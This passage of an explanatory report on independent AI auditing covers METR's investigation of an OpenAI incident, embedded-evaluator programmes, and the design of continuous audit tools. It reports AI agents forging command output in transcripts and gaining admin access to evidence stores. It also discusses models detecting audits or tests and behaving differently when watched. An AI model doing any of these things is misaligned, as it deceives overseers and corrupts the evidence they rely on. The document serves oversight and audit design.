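OpenAI extended the investigation after the investigators wrote in their drafts that the evidence was incomplete. The investigators had offered to publish with the existing data if they could describe its limits, and OpenAI at first preferred that because assembling more data would take time. Letting the investigators report gaps in the evidence may therefore have helped to get those gaps filled. OpenAI also deserves some credit because its own check confirmed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

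But both the transcripts and the messages came from OpenAI. Comparing them would expose a careless omission, but not whether someone had removed an agent's transcript together with its messages. Nothing suggests that anyone did this. The investigators also had a source that OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face had published its own account, which agreed with the transcripts about when the agents lost access.

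### What the investigators could not check

The investigators could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this internal research model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without it, nobody could rerun the test with different instructions to see what would have changed the agents' behaviour. They could read what the agents had done but could not produce new evidence the way an auditor does when she writes her own test questions.

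The investigators had to accept OpenAI's word on some points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They saw only one transcript from between June 26 and July 6, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

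Agents had also inserted false output into at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, to make it look as though a command had produced a different result. All the examples the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but a skilful forgery might leave no trace. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. In the hiring example, only the employer could distort the evidence, whereas here the system under investigation could do so without the developer's knowledge. A tamper-evident record would reveal later edits, but not these false outputs.

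Many transcripts were millions of tokens (pieces of words) long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that it made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Free computing and redactions

METR and Redwood took no fee from OpenAI, in keeping with their standard policy, but they accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off filters that had blocked cybersecurity material. The free use could not enrich the investigators as a fee might, but they depended on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence. Wijk and colleagues write that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time without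 AI assistance.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted. This statement is valuable because the investigators had seen the unpublished material.

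The arrangement gave OpenAI more influence over the report than Lam and colleagues would allow an auditee. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators corrected errors and changed the text's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

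The unusually candid footnote describes a conflict of interest that exists even without a fee. Readers can probably trust the main findings, which come with numbers and stated limits. The tone is a less reliable guide to how serious the incident was.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, which says the outside assessment informed its analysis. The investigators did not see that account beforehand or verify its claims, and METR did not endorse OpenAI's explanation of its safeguards.

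### What *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for

The investigators had to negotiate access and publication for a single case. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had set out what a regular system would require. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would use "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of the contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now do this kind of work, although the paper does not represent their employers' views.

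To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit work in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A new nonprofit would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

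The access they propose goes well beyond querying a model. Depending on the audit, it could include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, only a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises. Auditors should also be able to define their own measures rather than only validate the company's.

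Brundage and colleagues also want an audit report to state how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels":

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and speaks mainly about a particular system. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
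- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels measure how much an auditor must rely on the auditee's own claims. Auditors cannot reach the highest level partly because, as in the fairness audits, ruling out deception requires evidence that the auditee could not tailor to the audit, and most evidence about a model's training exists only inside the company.

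### Testing models during development

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for these *embedded evaluators*. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a company may use a model internally long before that, and the Hugging Face incident in July involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but a test of the final model clearly could not have revealed the July incident.

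Apollo also points to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test creates the same problem as a company that gives an auditor better answers than it gives its users. Records of ordinary internal use can help if the model did not mistake that use for a test.

In November, OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo that combines new tests with existing records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

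1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that something never happened. Suppose the evaluators read 3,000 records of internal use, drawn at random from a million, and find no attempts. They can be 95 percent confident only that attempts make up less than about 0.1 percent of the records, or about 1,000 of the million. If they recognise only half of the attempts they read, these limits double. The result therefore also depends on the claim about detection, so it makes sense to assess the two claims together.

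OpenAI and Apollo have unequal control over this evidence. Apollo can query intermediate versions of models and design its own tests, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement limits its access to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

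In a similar pilot at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. OpenAI chose the run, but choosing the largest one gives little reason for suspicion.

### Reviewing the developer's own tests

Transluce, another nonprofit research group, will instead judge tests that OpenAI has already written. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The group's staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well these tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

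This is close to indirect verification. OpenAI chose the questions and ran the tests, and Transluce looks for what the tests miss. Unless Transluce can also query the models, it won't learn how they would answer the missing questions, so it can more easily show that the tests are weak than that a model is safe.

Anthropic has a narrower arrangement with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, but under the current terms it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. As with the hiring audits, readers who see no bad reviews can't tell whether there were none or the company blocked them, even if Anthropic approves everything. Anthropic said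 it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits.

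METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly dispute |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

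Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations that preceded these terms.

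OpenAI's programme is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. In September, chief executive Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

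OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks the programme may well satisfy a weaker commitment to outside assessment in the White House Accord, which both companies signed in September.

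The companies differ most in when they can intervene. If Anthropic redacts something from METR's report, METR has already used it to reach a judgement and can tell readers whether the missing part matters. But if OpenAI withholds a document from Apollo, Apollo must judge without it and can't easily verify that OpenAI had a legitimate reason. The difference is one of degree, since Anthropic also withholds some categories of information and OpenAI also redacts reports.

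Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some confirmation is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, but the rule can also protect the company. If the only evidence of a problem is what employees say, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to attest. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research calls such rights to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the pilot. These rights will be useful only if readers notice the explanation and treat it as a reason for doubt.

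### Better evidence, closer ties

Embedded evaluators can follow leads that a reviewer of finished reports would never see. They can compare what a company writes with what its staff say, and learn which records exist before deciding what to request. The Hugging Face investigators needed three visits to obtain a nearly complete set of transcripts. A team that already knew the company's systems might have requested the right set on the first day.

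The same arrangement makes evaluators more dependent on their host, which supplies their desks, computers and permissions and decides whether to invite them back. They also spend months with its employees and will form the kind of personal impressions that biased the managers in the experiment Salisbury describes. Evaluators who never visit are less exposed to this influence, but they also learn less.

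Infobae reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports close contact, but bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there by agreement and answers to nobody with power over Anthropic. METR can publish a complaint if Anthropic restricts its access. This may be a strong deterrent while the programme attracts attention and a weaker one afterwards.

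Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a further problem, because its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs and will report their findings mainly to OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. If the researchers help fix a model and later tell the public how safe it is, they will be judging a product they helped build, which is a much clearer case of self-review than an evaluator judging her own tests.

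An evaluation organisation could reduce these risks by embedding only some of its staff with the developer. The embedded team would collect the evidence, and colleagues who had never worked with the developer would challenge the team's conclusions before publication. The developer would have to agree to let these colleagues see the confidential evidence. Rotating the embedded staff would also help, but their replacements would lack what they had learned about the company.

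### Who should pay

Anthropic and a group of evaluators disagree about what financial ties evaluators should have with developers. In an open letter, the group argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for an evaluation led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

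This objection extends beyond the evaluation fee, because a firm may be willing to lose one evaluation contract over an unwelcome finding but not a much larger partnership. The signatories may compete with consulting firms for this work, but that does not weaken the argument.

There are also good reasons to let developers pay for evaluations. They create the risks, and evaluating those risks is expensive, as the $400,000 of computing in six days suggests. If only organisations that raise their own money can take part, there may be too few evaluators, and those few will depend on donors with their own interests and opinions. Companies have long paid for their own financial audits. A large firm with many other clients may even find it easier to offend one developer than a small nonprofit would, because the nonprofit's work depends on access to a handful of developers.

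Critics can reply that financial auditors work under legal duties and professional standards that AI evaluators mostly lack. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting, and it is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. But refusing a fee solves only part of the problem, since METR took none from OpenAI and still felt the need to preserve a good relationship with it.

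Both sides could accept a common fund that developers pay into and somebody else uses to pay the evaluators, provided that the developers do not also choose the evaluators. CNA reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who carries out the reviews. The Gujarat experiment is poor evidence that a fund would be enough by itself, because the researchers combined the fund with other changes.

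Developers have little reason to give up the choice of evaluator, so a change would probably have to come from law. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers one attempt, California's bill SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations. To improve on the present agreements, such a law would have to settle who selects the verifier, who pays the verifier, and what evidence the verifier can demand.

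## What independence requires of audit tools that run alongside the system

Embedded evaluators stay with a developer for weeks or months, and auditors usually examine a hiring tool once a year. The developer may change the system the day after either finishes. HackerRank's 2024 audit relied on a test that was 14 months old. Auditors can keep their evidence more current by leaving behind software that continues to collect it.

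In *continuous auditing*, tools gather and check evidence while the system is in use. The idea comes from accounting, where researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s. In the hiring example, a tool would copy each decision as the software made it and recalculate the impact ratio every night. If the ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.75 after an update in March, the auditor could know by April.

The tool has to run where the decisions happen, on computers that the employer or its vendor controls. Their engineers install it, give it permissions and repair it when an upgrade breaks it. A continuous auditor therefore depends on the auditee every day and rarely watches this work, whereas a yearly auditor needs only one export and can watch someone produce it.

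Companies also run similar tools for their own purposes. A definition by the accounting firm KPMG, in Compact's *Continuous Auditing Continuous Monitoring*, distinguishes continuous auditing from *continuous monitoring* by who is responsible. In continuous auditing, an internal or external auditor collects the data. In continuous monitoring, management checks that its own controls work. Both may use the same software, so an employer's bias dashboard is monitoring even if the vendor sells it as an audit. An auditor should test such a dashboard before relying on it. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing* describes this practice, with internal auditors continually testing management's monitoring alongside their own continuous auditing.

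### Embedded modules and separate layers

*Continuous Auditing In ERP System Environments* compares audit designs for *enterprise resource planning* systems, the large programs in which companies keep their orders, stock and accounts. An *embedded audit module* is code inside the audited program that examines each transaction during processing and sets aside the ones the auditor wants to see. A *control layer* is a separate program that copies data from the audited system and runs its tests on the copy.

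| | Embedded module | Separate layer |
|---|---|---|
| When it sees an event | Immediately | When the next copy arrives |
| What it can see | Anything the program handles, even briefly | Only what the system stores or passes on |
| Danger to the system | A bug can slow or stop it | Small, unless reading the data overloads it |
| Daily help it needs | Developers must maintain it through every upgrade | Staff must keep the data flowing |
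| How the auditee could interfere | Switch off the module or change its rules | Change the data before the layer reads them |

If everyone is honest, an audit module embedded in the system gives the auditor better evidence than a separate layer that reads the database each night. A hiring tool, for example, may calculate a score and then overwrite it when a recruiter changes a setting. The module can record the first score, but the separate layer misses it. But the module is easier to disable, because the auditee's administrators control the program that contains it. It also creates a risk for the auditor, since an error in her code might stop her client from hiring anyone.

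*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018) describes a pilot in which Siemens tried the separate design. The monitoring system ran on top of the company's enterprise system and had read-only access to its application programs. The paper calls the monitoring system "completely independent", which is true of the software. But the people using it worked in the internal IT audit department of Siemens' US company, so an outsider would still have had to trust Siemens.

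The separate layer is better for independence because the auditor keeps control of the tests. It still needs a component inside the audited system to send it data, and that component should be small and simple enough for an outsider to inspect.

Neither design shows whether the auditor herself behaves well. In 2004 the accounting researchers Michael Alles, Alexander Kogan and Miklos Vasarhelyi proposed a "black box" log of the auditor's own actions, including her dealings with management and her choice of measures and models. A third party would keep the log, and the auditor could not edit it. This matters more in continuous auditing than in a yearly audit, because the auditor makes many small decisions that never appear in a report. Suppose she dismisses 11 alarms in the month before the client renews her contract. A regulator or another firm could find the dismissals in the log and ask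 her to justify them. However, the log would not record a phone call, and somebody still has to choose and pay the third party.

### One applicant's record

Suppose that the vendor of the hiring tool hosts the model and the employer hosts the software that receives applications. A man from group B applies on a Tuesday. The model gives him a score of 0.58, the cut-off is 0.60, and the software rejects him. A collector copies the decision into storage, the auditor's query counts it, and she judges the resulting ratio. In an ordinary deployment, control over these stages might look like this:

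| Stage | Who installs and updates the software | Who sets what it records or computes | Who holds the credentials and can switch it off | Who can read the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Vendor and employer | Vendor and employer | Vendor and employer | Vendor and employer |
| Collector | Employer's engineers | The same engineers, at the auditor's request | Employer's engineers | Employer and auditor |
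| Storage | Employer's administrators | Employer, which decides how long to keep records | Employer's administrators | Anyone they admit |
| Query | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor, but the employer can close her account | Auditor, and perhaps the employer |
| Judgement | No software needed | Auditor, under the criteria | Auditor, but the employer can end the contract | Auditor, then the employer |

The auditor can change her query at any time, but she can only query records that exist, and the employer controls which records are made.

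A record can first go missing at the event itself, if the collector is placed where it doesn't observe every decision. Suppose the employer's software had rejected the 40 applicants with incomplete files before sending anything to the model. A collector attached to the model would correctly record 760 decisions, and the auditor would calculate 0.83 instead of 0.75. She might want 0.75 if the criterion covers the whole selection process and 0.83 if it covers only the model, but the engineer who attached the collector to the model has already made that choice for her, probably without knowing it. She could have made the choice herself if the collector had been placed where applications arrive.

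The engineer also chooses which fields the collector copies. If he leaves out the cut-off, the auditor can't tell whether a falling ratio came from a new model or a stricter cut-off. He may have a good reason to leave out fields such as race and sex, because privacy law often limits what sensitive data a company may keep. The auditor needs a list of the omitted fields as well as the recorded ones.

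The collector's credentials let it read decisions and write records to storage. Anyone who holds them can write a record of a decision that never happened. An administrator who controls the storage can delete real records, or set every record to expire after 90 days to save money, so auditors can't compare this year's decisions with last year's.

If the employer can read the auditor's queries, it learns what she is looking for. If it sees her comparing scores from before and after the March update, it has time to prepare an explanation or reverse the update. Reversing it may be good for applicants, but the auditor should know that it happened.

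The auditor's judgement then depends on how well she understands all of this. A green light on a dashboard already reflects somebody's rule about what is acceptable, so she should work from the underlying records.

### AuditMAI and its two industrial cases

Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, propose a blueprint for software that would support most of these stages. They define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete audit questions. A scoping service helps to choose the questions, drawing on a description of the system and on databases of past AI incidents. Three more services handle the evidence:

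- The *setup service* prepares the collection. It lists the material the audit needs and the tools that can gather it. Some of the material may already exist, for example in logs that engineers keep for debugging or security.
- The *artefact management service* stores what the tools gather and combines it, so that one query can cover several parts of the system.
- The *analytics and reporting service* lets auditors use dashboards, ready-made queries or queries of their own.

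Waltersdorfer and colleagues derived the requirements for these services from two industrial research projects, in several rounds of workshops with the companies and agencies involved. In the first project, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details such as the operator's name from environmental permits. The log recorded software versions, times, the model's confidence in each answer and users' corrections. Waltersdorfer and colleagues call two internal groups auditors. The system's operators wanted to find patterns in its mistakes, and the agency's legal analysts wanted to check individual runs.

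In the second project, small companies stored their users' health data on a shared platform, where researchers could analyse the data if the users had consented. Audit questions included whether the platform had checked consent when it selected the data and which software libraries an analyst had used in a given study. The platform's operators counted as internal auditors and the analysts as external ones. But the operators also used the log to check what the analysts had done with the data, so the analysts were both auditors and subjects of the audit.

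These arrangements are sensible for finding faults, but they don't make an audit independent. An operator who knows the system may find faults faster than an outsider. Under the framework, anyone with authority to examine the system for a specific purpose is an auditor, even someone who runs it. The framework's four requirements are to identify the relevant material, collect it flexibly, automate the collection and make analysis easy. None of them concerns who may change the collector or delete its output.

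An organisation could satisfy all four and still let the same engineer run the model, configure the log and answer the audit questions. The blueprint also allows a stricter division, in which an outside firm operates the storage and analytics services. Waltersdorfer and colleagues had built only part of it, as a prototype called AuditBox, and were still planning a full evaluation. They also warn that selection and observer bias may have affected what they learned from the two projects.

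### Who makes the tools auditors use

Auditors rarely get to design the whole process, from recording an event to judging it. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 audit tools and draws on 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and searched for tools mainly in English until September 2023, so the results describe Western auditing of that period.

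Most of the tools help auditors set standards (184) or measure a system's performance (116). Far fewer help them get evidence in the first place. (These are the counts in the paper's text. Its table gives slightly higher ones, and some tools appear in more than one group.) Ojewale and colleagues divide the tools for getting evidence into two kinds:

| Kind of tool | Number | Built by for-profit companies | Open source |
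|---|---|---|---|
| Access that the system's operator provides, such as an interface for queries | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| Collection outside such interfaces, such as copying public pages or asking users to donate data | 42 | 19% | 74% |

Companies, often the ones under scrutiny, provide most of the access tools, and outsiders can seldom inspect how those tools work. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 12 tools, so 75 percent means nine tools.

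Interviewees gave examples of this dependence. Companies that vet auditors before letting them use an interface often require them to disclose in advance what they want to test. Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for interfaces that auditors relied on, and one interviewee called Twitter's prices "astronomical". Another said that companies usually let in only people willing to say nice things about the technology. Interviewees also described companies blocking the publication of results or unduly narrowing the scope of an audit.

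One internal auditor described being in the opposite position. Their team had built the infrastructure for testing algorithms, so nobody in the organisation could easily get a second opinion elsewhere. The interviewee thought that controlling the data sources gives an auditor power. This control improves the auditor's standing in the organisation, but it also removes a check on the auditor's own tests.

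Auditors who collect data without the company's help avoid this dependence but face other problems. A journalist said that programs for copying web pages "break all the time" and need constant repair. Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data that users had donated. The journalist still preferred to work from outside, because a system's outputs are what affect people and a company can limit what the auditors it invites in can see. Someone auditing a hiring tool has less choice, since rejected applicants' scores don't appear on any public page.

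### What developers log

Auditors might save effort by using the logs that developers already keep, as AuditMAI suggests. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined what such logs contain in 85 GitHub projects, selected because each used at least one of 20 code libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. The developers of these projects had presumably thought about such matters more than most.

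The researchers found 5,733 calls to these libraries. About 89 percent concerned privacy and 118, or 2 percent, concerned fairness. The number of calls exaggerates the difference, because one project can make the same call in hundreds of places. Forty-seven projects used tools for explaining a model's output, 26 used privacy tools, 14 fairness tools and 3 security tools.

They then collected the statements in the code that write something to a log. After removing those that only configured the logging software, they had 2,937, from which they drew a sample of 340. Two researchers sorted the sample by hand:

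| What the statement records | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly general messages for debugging | 249 | 73.2% |
| Settings for training the model | 48 | 14.1% |
| The model's performance, such as its accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| The model's learned parameters | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

No category covers fairness, privacy or explanations. Developers who ran fairness tests apparently looked at the results and did not log them. If none of the 340 statements recorded such a measure, the share among all 2,937 is probably below 1 percent. But the share of entries in a running system's log may differ, since one statement may run a million times and another never. Companies may also log more in their private systems than volunteers do in public code.

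Foalem and colleagues emailed 2,735 contributors to the projects and received 22 replies, a response rate of 0.8 percent. Twelve people answered a question about whether their logging supported responsible AI. Some said it helped a little with checking for bias, and one blamed a lack of commitment from the organisation's leadership. The replies can illustrate the code analysis but are too few to confirm it.

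As a remedy, they propose logging the missing measures, including ratios of selection rates between groups. This would help a team monitoring its own model, but it would be the wrong thing for an independent auditor to rely on, because a logged impact ratio of 0.83 depends on somebody's choices about which applicants to count and what counts as selection. If the log holds the individual decisions, including the exclusions, the auditor can calculate the ratio herself and try other definitions.

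### Five requirements

The weak points in the applicant's record, and the auditors' complaints about access, suggest five conditions for an independent tool:

1. It can read from the audited system but not write to it.
2. It does not change how the system behaves.
3. The auditee cannot change its settings unnoticed.
4. It stores its records outside the auditee's control.
5. The person who assesses the evidence neither built the collector nor runs it.

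Read-only access is the easiest to arrange because an administrator can grant it with an ordinary permission. It protects the employer from the auditor's mistakes and guards against suspicion that she created the evidence.

A read-only tool can still affect the system. If the hiring software waits for the collector to finish before responding, a slow collector delays every applicant. If the collector's storage fails, the employer must either stop processing applications or continue without recording them. Stopping would give the audit tool a large effect on hiring, so the auditor should normally let the software continue and record when the gap occurred.

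Some tools deliberately combine recording with control. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes software that checks an AI agent's planned actions, can pause, modify or reverse them, and writes the evidence record of each decision. Tallam, who works for the software vendor Kamiwaza, reports that a reference implementation of the core made each decision in a few microseconds. The software may therefore have a negligible effect on the agent's speed, but it is designed to change what the agent does.

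Audit software that can change a system's actions can prevent harm that a read-only collector would only record. An auditor should treat this software as part of the system under audit. If it reduces an agent's payment from $50,000 to $5,000, its log can show that it intervened, but the bank's statement is better evidence of how much the company paid. If the auditor ran the software herself, she would be judging her own interventions.

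Under the third condition, the employer can change the collector, but the auditor must be notified. The employer needs to be able to switch off a collector that crashes its servers or copies data it has no right to copy. The auditor should automatically receive a copy of every change to the settings, and the collector should send a regular signal so that she notices if it stops running. A machine's hardware can also sign a statement of which code it ran.

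Knowing that records are missing changes what the auditor can conclude. If 40 of the 800 records are missing and she doesn't know it, she reports an impact ratio of 0.83. If she knows that 40 are missing but not whose they are, she can calculate that the true ratio is between about 0.73 and 1. That range is too wide for a pass, which gives the employer a reason to find the records. The count of 800 has to come from a source other than the collector, such as the job board, because the collector cannot count decisions it did not receive.

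Storing records outside the auditee's control prevents its administrators from quietly deleting them after the event. The auditor or a third party can hold the copies, encrypted if necessary and for no longer than the law allows. A tamper-evident record is a weaker substitute because it reveals a deletion but doesn't undo it. Neither protects against false data entering the collector, so the auditor still needs outside sources.

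The last condition follows from the argument for separating the tester from the reviewer. Another person in the same firm can partly meet it. An audit firm with only one engineer could ask another firm to review the collector's design before anyone installs it, which costs less than hiring a second team for the whole audit.

### An auditor that sells the monitoring tool

An audit firm fails the fifth condition if it sells the employer a dashboard for monitoring bias and then audits the hiring tool using the dashboard's data. If the dashboard loses records when many people apply at once, the auditor can't report the problem without telling every customer that her firm's product is faulty. She therefore has a financial reason to stay silent, in addition to the ordinary difficulty of seeing her own mistakes.

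Accountants have rules for this situation. IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* apply to the use of any technology, including future technology as far as possible. According to IRBA's *Overview of Code* (2024), published by South Africa's audit regulator, they took effect for audits of financial statements for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2024. The revised code deals with three activities that matter here:

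- *Selling technology.* A firm that sells or licenses technology to an audit client may be providing a service through it. The limits on services to audit clients then apply, even if no accountant does any work by hand.
- *Hosting and operating.* A firm must not take on management's responsibilities for an audit client. Hosting the client's data on its behalf counts as doing so, and so does operating or monitoring its IT systems.
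- *Collecting data for the audit.* A firm may receive and keep the client's data in order to carry out the audit.

The code also bars a firm from providing IT services to a listed company or other public-interest client if those services might create a self-review threat to the audit.

The rule against hosting still allows records to be kept outside the auditee's control, because under the code it depends on what the data are for. An auditor may keep a copy of the hiring decisions as audit evidence. But if the employer deletes its originals and relies on her copy, she becomes its record-keeper and would be auditing records that she maintains. The employer should therefore keep its own complete records, which also gives the auditor something to compare with her copy.

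These rules bind accountants who audit financial statements. The code has a separate part for other assurance work, and many people who audit AI systems are not accountants. New York's hiring law bars anyone who has helped develop, distribute or use a hiring tool from auditing it, but a bias dashboard is a different product. An auditor of AI systems who wants to follow the accountants' example should either sell a customer the dashboard or audit that customer, not both. If she has already sold it, another firm can do the audit using the raw decisions.

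### An alarm that the auditee sets

An alarm saves the auditor from reading every record. Suppose 100 people from each group apply every month, and over the long run the tool advances 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The true impact ratio is 0.75, but each month's figure varies by chance. An alarm set to go off below 0.80 would do so in roughly six months out of ten. If the employer lowered the setting to 0.60, the alarm would go off in about one month out of eight.

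The employer can give a respectable reason for the change. Even if the tool advanced 40 percent of both groups, an alarm at 0.80 would go off by chance in about one month out of ten. Staff who investigate several false alarms will start to ignore the real ones. The employer could also reduce false alarms by calculating the ratio over six months instead of one, but it would then take longer to notice a real problem.

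The auditee may set the alarm threshold if the tool sends the auditor every decision, because she can then apply 0.80 to the same records, or combine the months and find 0.75. If the tool keeps only the alarms, the employer's threshold determines what evidence exists. She can then learn very little from a year without alarms, so she should set the threshold herself before the audit period begins. In either case, she should receive a record of each change to the threshold, so that she can ask an employer that lowers it just after an alarm to explain why.

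### A system that recognises the tool

A company can write software that detects an audit tool and behaves better when the tool is present, and a capable language model may learn to do this even if no one intends it. Read-only access does not prevent this, because a system may be able to detect a tool that never writes anything.

A system's ability to detect the collector is harmless if the collector records every decision. If a hiring system treats applicants fairly whenever the collector is running, and the collector always runs, then the system always treats them fairly. The danger is that the collector will miss some decisions. A vendor might send some applications to a second copy of the model that has no collector, or the system might detect that the collector has stopped for maintenance and change its behavior.

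The auditor can reduce this danger by having the collector copy everything and choosing her sample afterwards, somewhere the auditee can't see. The system then has no information about which decisions she will examine. She can check for a hidden second copy the same way she checks for applicants missing from an export, by drawing random names from the job board's list and searching for them in the collector's records.

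Test inputs are harder to disguise. If an auditor sends invented applicants through the system, they need to look like real ones and arrive the same way, perhaps through the public application form. The auditor also needs to tell someone at the employer about them so that they can be left out of its hiring statistics, but should do so only after the software has made its decisions.

An AI agent with access to computers can interfere with an audit if it recognizes that it is being audited. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had enough access to alter the message board that investigators later used as evidence. Evidence should therefore be stored outside the system's reach as well as outside the auditee's control. The auditor should keep its credentials off every machine the agent can use, including those of the auditee's security team.

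## Records that reveal whether they were altered

If the auditor stores the evidence, the employer has to trust her not to change it, just as she had to trust the employer. Suppose they later disagree about whether the hiring software rejected a particular applicant in March. Each has a file that supports their account, and a regulator can't tell who has edited theirs. A tamper-evident record can settle the dispute, because anyone can check whether it still matches what the two sides agreed on at the time.

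### From an ordinary log to a hash chain

Suppose the hiring tool's log contains four decisions:

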